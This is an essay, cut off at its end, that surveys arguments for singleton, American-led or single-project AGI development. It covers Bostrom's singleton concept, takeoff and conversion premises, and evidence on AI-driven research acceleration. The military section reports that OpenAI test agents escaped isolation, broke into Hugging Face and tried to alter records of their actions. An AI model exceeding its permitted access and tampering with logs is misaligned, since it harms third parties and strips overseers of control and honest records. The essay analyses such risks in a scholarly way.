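# Unipolar, Entente and Single-Project Strategies for AGI, 2024 to 2026

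## What a singleton is, and the older argument for one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, though authors differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Between 2024 and 2026, some writers, company heads and officials argued that one country, coalition or project should lead or fully control the development of such systems. Some wanted the United States to dominate. Others wanted an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI and then draws other states in on its terms. Still others proposed merging the most advanced work of a country or bloc into a single organisation. Opponents proposed treaties to stop or slow the work, threats to sabotage any bid for sole control, and ways to keep power widely spread.

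A world is usually called unipolar if one actor holds the most advanced AI and the power that comes with it, and multipolar if several do. People worried about AI had been arguing over the choice between the two since the late 1990s, in philosophy papers, on mailing lists and on blogs. Their central term was "singleton", which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, founder of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced in this sense.

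### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom (1998) told the readers of a mailing list that he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He said that a singleton could have one mind or contain a great many independent minds, and that the concept had more to do with global efficiency. A wasteful race to colonise space, of the kind the economist Robin Hanson had modelled, could not happen in a world with a singleton.

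Some years later, *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach.

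This definition leaves the agency's form almost entirely open. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who hold them would count as the agency. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another could have the same effect. Once enough people keep it and can catch and punish cheats, outsiders gain by joining and the code spreads to everyone. If it prescribes enough to steer world society towards common goals, the result is a singleton. People in a singleton could still pursue their own ends, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions that hardly anyone notices from day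 to day.

A singleton could arise through a superpower's conquest or through a strong enough set of self-enforcing norms, so an argument for a singleton does not by itself favor any particular winner.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. His examples are dangerous arms races, a scramble for the resources of space, evolutionary pressures that lead humanity to a dreadful outcome, and one state or clique gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it against everyone else. In the last case the winner might itself become a singleton, but Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

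Bostrom gives the case against a singleton in the same paper. If one country ruins its economy today, rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology seeps in, and the example of better-run neighbours encourages reform. A singleton would have no neighbours, so if it went bad, the whole civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom forecast that Earth-originating life will, more likely than not, eventually form a singleton, but on whether that would be welcome he wrote only that singletons could be good, bad or neutral.

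### The argument in five premises

The case for a singleton is spread across about fifteen years of writing by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Neither set it out as one numbered argument, so the division into five premises is a reconstruction.

The takeoff premise is that AI will improve fast enough to turn a small lead into a very large one. Bostrom's essay *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains an early version. He thought getting from present AI to human level was much harder than getting from human level to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days rather than years. If two projects improve along the same curve, their capability doubles every *d* months, and one is *L* months behind the other, then the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. With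 a three-month lead and a doubling time of one year, that factor is about 1.2. With a doubling time of one week, it is about 8,000. This is only an illustration, because nobody has a unit of capability that would make the calculation rigorous, but it shows how much the premise depends on the doubling time.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide public. In *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace (2014) summarises his argument that a second project may start its takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. In the historical races Bostrom looked at, leaders were ahead by a few months to a few years, and a fast enough takeoff would finish within such a lead.

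The conversion premise is that the holder of a large lead in AI can turn it into control over rivals. Bostrom calls the position that would allow this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to threaten destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

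Whoever gains a decisive advantage might not use it to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would be more likely to do so than a human group. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program together might far outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because the copies might have different owners. She notes that new technologies usually spread to many owners.

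The need premise is that several independent powers cannot handle the dangers, so the world requires one point of decision. Bostrom made the longest case for it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. None drawn so far has been black, which would mean a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people and governments act from a wide range of motives, with a few individuals willing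 to destroy everything even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

Different black balls would need different remedies. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the remedy would be surveillance close enough to stop each would-be bomber. If a new weapon gave a great advantage to whichever state struck first, the states themselves would be the danger, so domestic policing would not help and only effective global governance would work. In a footnote, Bostrom puts a race to superintelligence in the second group. Competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before the system is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

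Bostrom cites the Cold War as a reason not to wait until the danger is plain. Both superpowers lived for decades under a threat they fully understood, yet they managed only limited disarmament.

Bostrom asks only for a capacity to settle the few disputes that could wreck civilisation, and writes that it need not extend to other issues. A treaty body with real powers would be enough. In theory, one superpower could also provide it by becoming dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Bostrom does not recommend either, and warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018) replied to an early version of the paper. Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the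 world more vulnerable in this way, and stressed the harm that too much reliance on governance could do. He and Bostrom disagree over which disaster is likelier, a black ball or a bad government that rules the whole world.

The trust premise is that someone can choose or bind the holder of such power so that the holder uses it well. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) ambitiously tried to show how. He assumed that a small team might launch a superintelligence and asked what the team should tell it to do. He proposed referring the question back to humanity. The machine would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up farther together, and would act where people's wishes agreed.

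Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for A, but in Yudkowsky's sense his volition is for B, so a helper should give him box B. The machine would act on the volition of all humankind in the same way. It would act with more confidence where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, and would need far less agreement to hold back from an action than to take it. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky also considered whether a trusted person, a "Last Judge", should review the predicted outcome and be able to switch the machine off.

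The proposal matters here because it denies the winner extra say over the outcome. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, *a priori*, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He also wanted to remove any motive to fight over who starts the machine, since others have less reason to stop a project that gives everyone a say in the outcome. He admitted that the programmers would still have a good deal of influence, because they decide whether and how to consult humanity.

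As an answer to the trust premise, coherent extrapolated volition was never developed beyond a sketch. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay itself that parts of it were out of date within two days. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems, the great difficulty of implementing such a program and the possibility that human values do not converge. A third problem is more relevant to the proposals of the 2020s. The scheme constrains the machine, but if a government or company controls the machine, somebody still has to constrain that government or company. Yudkowsky's essay offers little for this beyond the hope that the leaders are cautious and decent.

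The path premise, that someone can reach the position without war, sabotage or a reckless race, got the least attention of the five. Bostrom's 2005 paper has a sentence or two on the risks of creating a singleton by force when opponents have significant powers. The chapter in his 2014 book adds that governments that foresee an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that might follow once AI does the work of improving AI) may want to monitor the leading projects or take them over. One participant in Grace's reading group suggested that outsiders might stop a small group on the brink of such an advantage with an attack like Operation Opera, Israel's 1981 air strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

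The path to a singleton can also weaken the grounds for trusting whoever builds it, because a harder race makes the winner less likely to share. The essay *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* argues that, under Yudkowsky's scheme, a team racing against China in a Cold War atmosphere would find it hard to accept that Chinese wishes should count in the result.

Takeoff and conversion are needed only for the route to a singleton that starts from a lead. Bostrom thought that support for a singleton might also grow without anyone having a lead, either gradually, as coordination problems became more pressing, or quickly after a catastrophe, as support for the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of two world wars. Most of the later proposals for American, allied or centralised control depend on a lead, so all five premises matter for them.

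### Why many writers left it behind

In the decade before 2024, many people working on AI safety stopped basing their arguments on the idea that one machine or one team would take charge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already given the main reason in a guest contribution to Grace's notes. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one coalition. A small group with a better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage is large enough to outweigh its size. It also usually earns more by selling or leasing the technology than by hoarding it. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage must therefore explain why AI is unusual.

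Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and added in the discussion that a 1,000-fold rise would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A participant objected that the team could instead aim at a smaller target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with theft. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change, especially if it took the world by surprise, would produce a decisive advantage. They disagreed about the takeoff premise, and the conversion premise is much weaker if progress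 is gradual.

The reading list in the EA Forum (2020) entry on the subject includes two essays from 2019. Christiano's essay on what failure might look like describes humans gradually losing control to many AI systems spread through the economy. In a reply of sorts, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even a soft takeoff can end in a decisive strategic advantage. The older view therefore still had defenders, and the question of takeoff speed remained open.

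Distrust of any single holder was a separate reason to oppose a singleton, and it does not depend on takeoff speed. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had proposed an alternative in a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a participant in Grace's group transcribed. He favoured "a large ecology of intelligent agents and humans" living under a constitution, with AI systems monitoring other AI systems because humans would be too slow. Any member who broke the rules would face the rest. This proposal shares Bostrom's concern with enforcement but makes many parties responsible for it. The constitution would fail if one member grew stronger than all the others, so takeoff speed matters here too. Bostrom has since moved some way toward shared ownership, with a 2025 proposal for open investment in AI companies.

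There was also doubt about whether one team had the right to act for everybody. Yudkowsky had felt the moral side of this doubt in 2004. Bostrom's vulnerable-world paper describes a statistical side, the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several actors share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone. Suppose ten careful, well-meaning teams each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is time to take drastic action on the world's behalf. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The usual remedy is for the teams to consult one another and act on a joint judgement, which a team that believes it is in a secret race will not do.

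### Lead, monopoly, hegemony, singleton

Different kinds of supremacy are easy to confuse in these debates, so the following terms should be kept distinct. Hegemony has its ordinary meaning from international relations.

| Term | What one actor has | What others can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | AI that is some months or years ahead of a rival's | Catch up, copy or steal |
| Development monopoly | The sole right, or the sole ability, to build the most advanced AI | Govern themselves in everything else |
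| Hegemony | Enough power to set the main terms on which states deal with one another | Keep their own governments and armies, and resist at a price |
| Singleton | The final decision at the highest level, and the means to keep it | Nothing that threatens its supremacy |

A decisive strategic advantage is a capacity, so it is not on the list. An actor who has it could create a singleton but may decide not to. A development monopoly does not have to belong to a state, since an international agency could hold one and govern nothing else.

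The closest historical test is the period from July 1945, when the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded its own. During those four years the United States had both a lead and a development monopoly, since only it could build the weapon, but it had no way short of war to preserve that monopoly. Its hegemony covered western Europe and Japan but not the Soviet sphere. There was no singleton, because Stalin's government made its own decisions throughout.

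Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the US nuclear monopoly to show that an actor who may hold a decisive advantage does not always use it to create a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes two courses open to the United States. The country could have waged preventive nuclear war, as the mathematician John von Neumann advocated, or used the monopoly to bring about a world government with itself at the centre. The magazine counts the philosopher Bertrand Russell among the occasional supporters of preventive war, but Perkins (1994) argues that Russell's call for war was conditional. Russell hoped that the threat alone would persuade the Soviets to accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

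It is doubtful that the threat would have worked. In Grace's reading group, one participant suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities with its few bombs and built more while its enemy was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a very large part of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, that it had good air defences, and that it would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The reply seems stronger, though nobody can settle a counterfactual like this. Destroying cities with a handful of bombs is well short of controlling a continent. If the reply is right, the United States had a great advantage but perhaps never a decisive one.

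Bostrom also explains the restraint partly by governments' aversion to risk. Another member of the group argued that the United States would probably have declined a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction, while a machine without such scruples might accept it. The historical case is therefore better evidence about human holders of power than about artificial ones.

Washington instead proposed giving an international agency control of nuclear energy and a monopoly on its development. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan in June 1946. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The agency would not have set taxes or borders, so it would not have been a singleton by Bostrom's definition. But if it had become the only body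 with access to nuclear weapons, it would have had at least the beginnings of the power to put down any challenge.

The Soviet Union refused because it expected the Western majority in the United Nations to outvote it, and because it would have had to stop its own bomb programme while the Americans still had theirs. Bostrom notes that most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured international control, but by then they had little influence. The two governments lacked trust, since each would have had to rely on a body it thought the other might capture.

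Meanwhile the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. Shulman (2011), a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, dates the first tests of the first five nuclear powers to 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and notes that the Soviet bomb owed much to espionage. Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that the spying saved the Soviets only a year or two. Even without it, the American monopoly would have ended in the early 1950s.

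Shulman draws a different lesson for AI. A four-year lead in bombs left rivals free to catch up. If an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, he argues, a lead of the same length would let the leading power make its monopoly permanent, using far fewer resources and losing far fewer lives than the United States would have in keeping its nuclear monopoly. That may be right, but it depends on the takeoff premise. The atomic bomb provides no evidence for or against that premise, because a bomb does not help design the next one. The record is discouraging on conversion, trust and path. The United States was unwilling, and perhaps unable, to use its lead to the full, and its offer to share control failed because the Soviet Union did not believe in it.

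Each proposal made between 2024 and 2026 keeps some of the five premises (takeoff, conversion, need, trust and path) and changes or rejects others. Every position below is assessed against all five.

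## Can a lead in AI be turned into control over rivals?

A small lead in AI can give one country, coalition or project control over its rivals only if the lead grows large (the takeoff premise) and the leader can then use it against them (the conversion premise).

Writers on the subject describe three routes from a lead in AI to control over rivals. AI could speed up AI research so much that the leader pulls far ahead, the leader's economy could outgrow all the others, or the leader could gain weapons or cyber capabilities that its rivals cannot resist. The first route only widens the lead, because a government with vastly better AI still needs wealth or force to make another government do what it wants. A takeoff in AI research therefore leads to control only if it produces economic or military superiority.

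### How far ahead the United States is

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China's best models about six to seven months behind America's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites the same figure from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for the gap between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and adds that the gap could widen to nine months.

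Other measures give different results. In October 2026 Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that top Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent on benchmark scores, down from about 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. He relied on LiveBench, a test on which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Yet on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks, Tom's Hardware reports a score of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Some of the difference arises because the second comparison uses a newer American model, but the choice of test matters too. If the leading models already score above 80 out of 100, their scores cannot differ by much. On LiveBench, the DeepSeek model misses about 14 per cent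 more points than Anthropic's.

The gap also depends on how much a follower can learn from the leader. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves a lot of energy by riding close behind another. These companies train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven. Without this help, by the same estimate, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. So about half of the potential American lead is lost, though the US government and American companies can influence how much. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation.

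Chinese companies also give their technology away. In July 2026 Moonshot AI posted the weights of Kimi K3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), judged it likely to be the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight model. Any government with enough chips can now run such a model, which makes it harder for one country to keep others far behind the frontier.

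A single figure for the gap in computing power would be less informative than it sounds. The number of chips inside China is a poor guide, because Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips elsewhere in Asia, and DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's. Even an exact count would reveal little about how good each side's models are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes a slope from Epoch AI's data that implies about 4.5 more points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities for each doubling of training compute. Other things equal, a country with half its rival's training compute would therefore score about 4.5 points lower, a little over a quarter of the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once,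 so a country with half the chips could run only about half as many.

### What a lead in months amounts to

The table gives the ratio between leader and follower for three leads, calculated as 2 to the power of (lead ÷ doubling time). The two longer leads, 12 and 24 months, are the ends of the range Anthropic wants democracies to have.

| Lead | Capability doubles every 4 months | Capability doubles every 7 months |
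|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | about 1.5 |
| 12 months | 8 | about 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | about 10.8 |

The doubling times come from measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete, judged by the time a human expert would need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, first found that this length doubled about every seven months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, say that it has doubled about every three months since 2024, so a doubling time of four months is cautious by recent standards. At four months, a lead of six and a half months gives a ratio of about 3, and the 13 or 14 months by which China would trail without American help give a ratio of about 10.

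None of these is a ratio of power. The size of a ratio depends on the units. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of Epoch's index so that they can multiply it. On that scale, the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are a ratio of almost nine million. Over the same period, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them, at most, about four times as productive. The larger ratio doesn't mean that Anthropic became millions of times more powerful, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that its magnitude depends on how one defines the scale.

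Task length is easier to interpret, but it has a similar problem. An AI that can finish eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate does not give its owner eight times the influence of a rival whose AI manages one-hour tasks. The difference might hardly matter, or it might be decisive, for example if breaking into a particular network takes an expert at least eight hours. Influence also depends on factories, soldiers, energy, allies and the rival's defences. The table shows how a lead grows with the speed of progress, but not how useful that lead is, which has to be judged separately for each route to control.

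### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and eight other economists show why it might not. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable for the same training compute, and more capable AI finds better algorithms sooner, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or chips only if a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent.

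They rewrite this condition as a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. The economists set it at 1 because both seem to have roughly tripled each year. For the effect of algorithms on capability they use 6.5, the same slope they use for compute. The effect of capability on research effort must then be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's index has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

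Nobody has directly measured how much each index point speeds up engineers, so the economists estimate it roughly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. By the time the index had risen sixteen points, Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold, or 9 per cent per point. Reaching 15 per cent per point would have taken a gain of about ninefold. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the effect to grow as models improve. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, say they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

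In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report that, in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the 2025 models. Anthropic says that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

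OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on such agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

Most of these numbers measure activity, and a company can spend more on agents and merge more code without finding better algorithms any faster. If research effort has grown this quickly while algorithms have improved no faster than before, the return to research is now below 1, and AI would have to add more than 15 per cent per point to start an acceleration.

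An outside test by METR produced more modest results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR gave six AI models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1 per cent had recently taken roughly 16 hours of human work. The models started from a highly optimised record of March 2026, with budgets of up to $10,000, and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may quickly collect all the fruit within its reach and leave the rest to people, so a burst of AI-made improvements need not continue.

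Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all of the research. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate this research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI uses around 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than present systems, the same computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

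Whether such a workforce would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. If *r* is greater than 1, each improvement adds enough artificial researchers for the next one to arrive sooner, while below 1 progress slows down. Central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the uncertainty is large, and in two of the fields the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1.

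With the average of these estimates, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress after about 17 months is ten times as fast as at present. The paper does not model two rivals, but its numbers allow an estimate of how this would affect a lead. Suppose that a follower moves along the same curve six months behind and learns nothing from the leader. At the start the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good. At a steady pace it would stay 2.5 times as good, but after 17 months of acceleration it is about 50 times as good, which is the kind of very large advantage that the takeoff premise requires.

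The advantage would be temporary. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will reach physical limits. The leader would then slow down and the follower would close the gap, so the leader would have only a limited time to gain control by other means.

Several things could stop the acceleration before it creates such a gap. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and if experiments must grow as fast as the largest training runs, the available data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The estimates of *r* also come from years when compute grew very quickly, and may credit algorithms with gains that came from more chips.

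Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. AI learns fastest where it can check its own answers quickly, as in programming and mathematics. A company could therefore have a runaway acceleration in AI research but much slower gains in medicine, manufacturing or war, which would also make its lead harder to turn into control over rivals.

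Some forecasts are more confident than these papers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The economists' estimate and the larger group's paper are compatible, since one describes the present and the other a time after full automation. Chan and colleagues accept that current AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are getting close. Cunningham and colleagues want the companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to officials and outside auditors. Without this evidence, the takeoff premise is a serious possibility but has not been established.

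### Growth that outruns everyone else's

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a way to reach a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Countries now grow roughly exponentially. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times the size. AGI could change this, because a country could spend its output on AI systems and robots that do the work of people and produce still more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

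Forethought, a research organisation, models a country's output as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is its starting output and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, if two blocs neither trade with each other nor share technology, and one starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40, the larger bloc's share keeps rising. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown only two and a half times, and the larger has about 86 per cent of world output. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

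The leader would need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise that share above half, and notes that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

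The leader must also be willing to give up some trade. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. It argues that if economies were doubling every year or faster, a country might accept such a loss to gain lasting dominance, or might cut its trade ties gradually and avoid most of the loss.

Countries behind the frontier can copy what others have invented, which is the objection Forethought finds hardest to answer. A single chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Countries can also steal designs through espionage and reverse-engineer robots and chips.

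The leading country's own companies would also spread the technology, because AI would provide cheap intellectual work while most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. An American company could profit greatly from having its AI direct workers in German factories, but Germany would then have the new robots. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban very profitable sales, which would make Americans poorer.

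Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. Without either effort, competition between American companies would probably spread the technology.

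Jeffrey Ding, an American political scientist, uses history to argue that being first matters less than people think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the countries that rise are those that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and used machine tools across its industries. Germany's strength in newer fields such as chemicals did not give it the same advantage. If AI is similar, a few months' lead in the best model matters less than the years that firms take to reorganise around the technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the same in *AI as Normal Technology*.

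Current evidence fits Ding's view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Physical construction is also slow. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to the same paper, and power and capital may limit further growth in compute.

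This evidence comes from a period in which people have to adopt new technology themselves. If AGI could redesign a factory and robots could rebuild it, adoption might be much faster than in any of Ding's cases. Forethought's argument depends on something like this, since it requires output to double at least every couple of years. It may also depend on AI that is good at physical work, which success in AI research would not guarantee.

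Even if one country produced nearly everything, it would not necessarily control the others. A country with a shrinking share of world output can keep its government and its nuclear weapons, as North Korea has done with a tiny economy. Extreme growth would probably make the leader a hegemon, but to become a singleton it would have to turn its wealth into military superiority. Forethought deliberately does not address whether rivals would use force to stop the leader. It does describe how the economic lead could last. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that took most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead could keep its share after others caught up in technology.

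### Military and cyber superiority

Force is the most direct route to control, but there is little evidence about it. The leader would have to deploy new weapons before a rival could respond, stop the rival from striking back, and keep its own position safe afterwards. The United States did not achieve this against the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had the atomic bomb.

Chan and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research or operations, for example in cyberspace, into a decisive one. They argue that states can check one another only while none of them can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research institute, similarly warn that an AI might find so many weaknesses in a rival's networks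 that a first cyber strike would leave the rival unable to respond in kind. They think governments should prepare for this possibility, but note that new technologies other than the atomic bomb have rarely produced weapons with an immediate and decisive effect. They add that an armed force's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than having it first.

AI can already break into real organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI had about 1,200 agents working on cyber tests that were supposed to keep them isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents then tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

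Disabling a nuclear-armed rival would be much harder than breaking into a company. The attacker would have to reach submarines at sea and command systems that may have no connection to the internet, and disable nearly all of them at once. It could not rehearse the attack on the real targets. A rival with even a few missiles left could threaten more damage than most governments would accept. Defenders would use AI too. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to advance together in cyberspace, although organisations may be slow to install the fixes their AI finds.

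New physical weapons would take longer, because engineers have to test them and factories have to make them. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much if experiments and supplies of special materials remain slow. Attackers can have an advantage in biology, because a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and deliver a vaccine. A pandemic would do terrible harm to a rival, but it would not give the attacker control and could easily spread to the attacker's own population.

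The leader would also need AI that follows instructions. The Hugging Face attack was a sign of capability, but the agents also acted outside the task that OpenAI had set. A government that gave such systems control of an attack on another state could not be confident about where they would stop, and a stronger AI would make this worse unless its developers had first made it follow instructions reliably.

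Rivals are unlikely to wait to be attacked. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive lead could prompt other states to take or threaten preemptive action. A government that believes it will soon be unable to resist has a reason to act while it still can, even if it overestimates the advantage the leader would gain.

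## The case for American dominance in AGI

The fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead is also a reason to try to gain one first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for this in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence far enough ahead of China that they can slow down for safety, and then to set the terms for everyone else. He calls his outlook AGI realism and, in the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, reduces it to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up".

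### Aschenbrenner's argument

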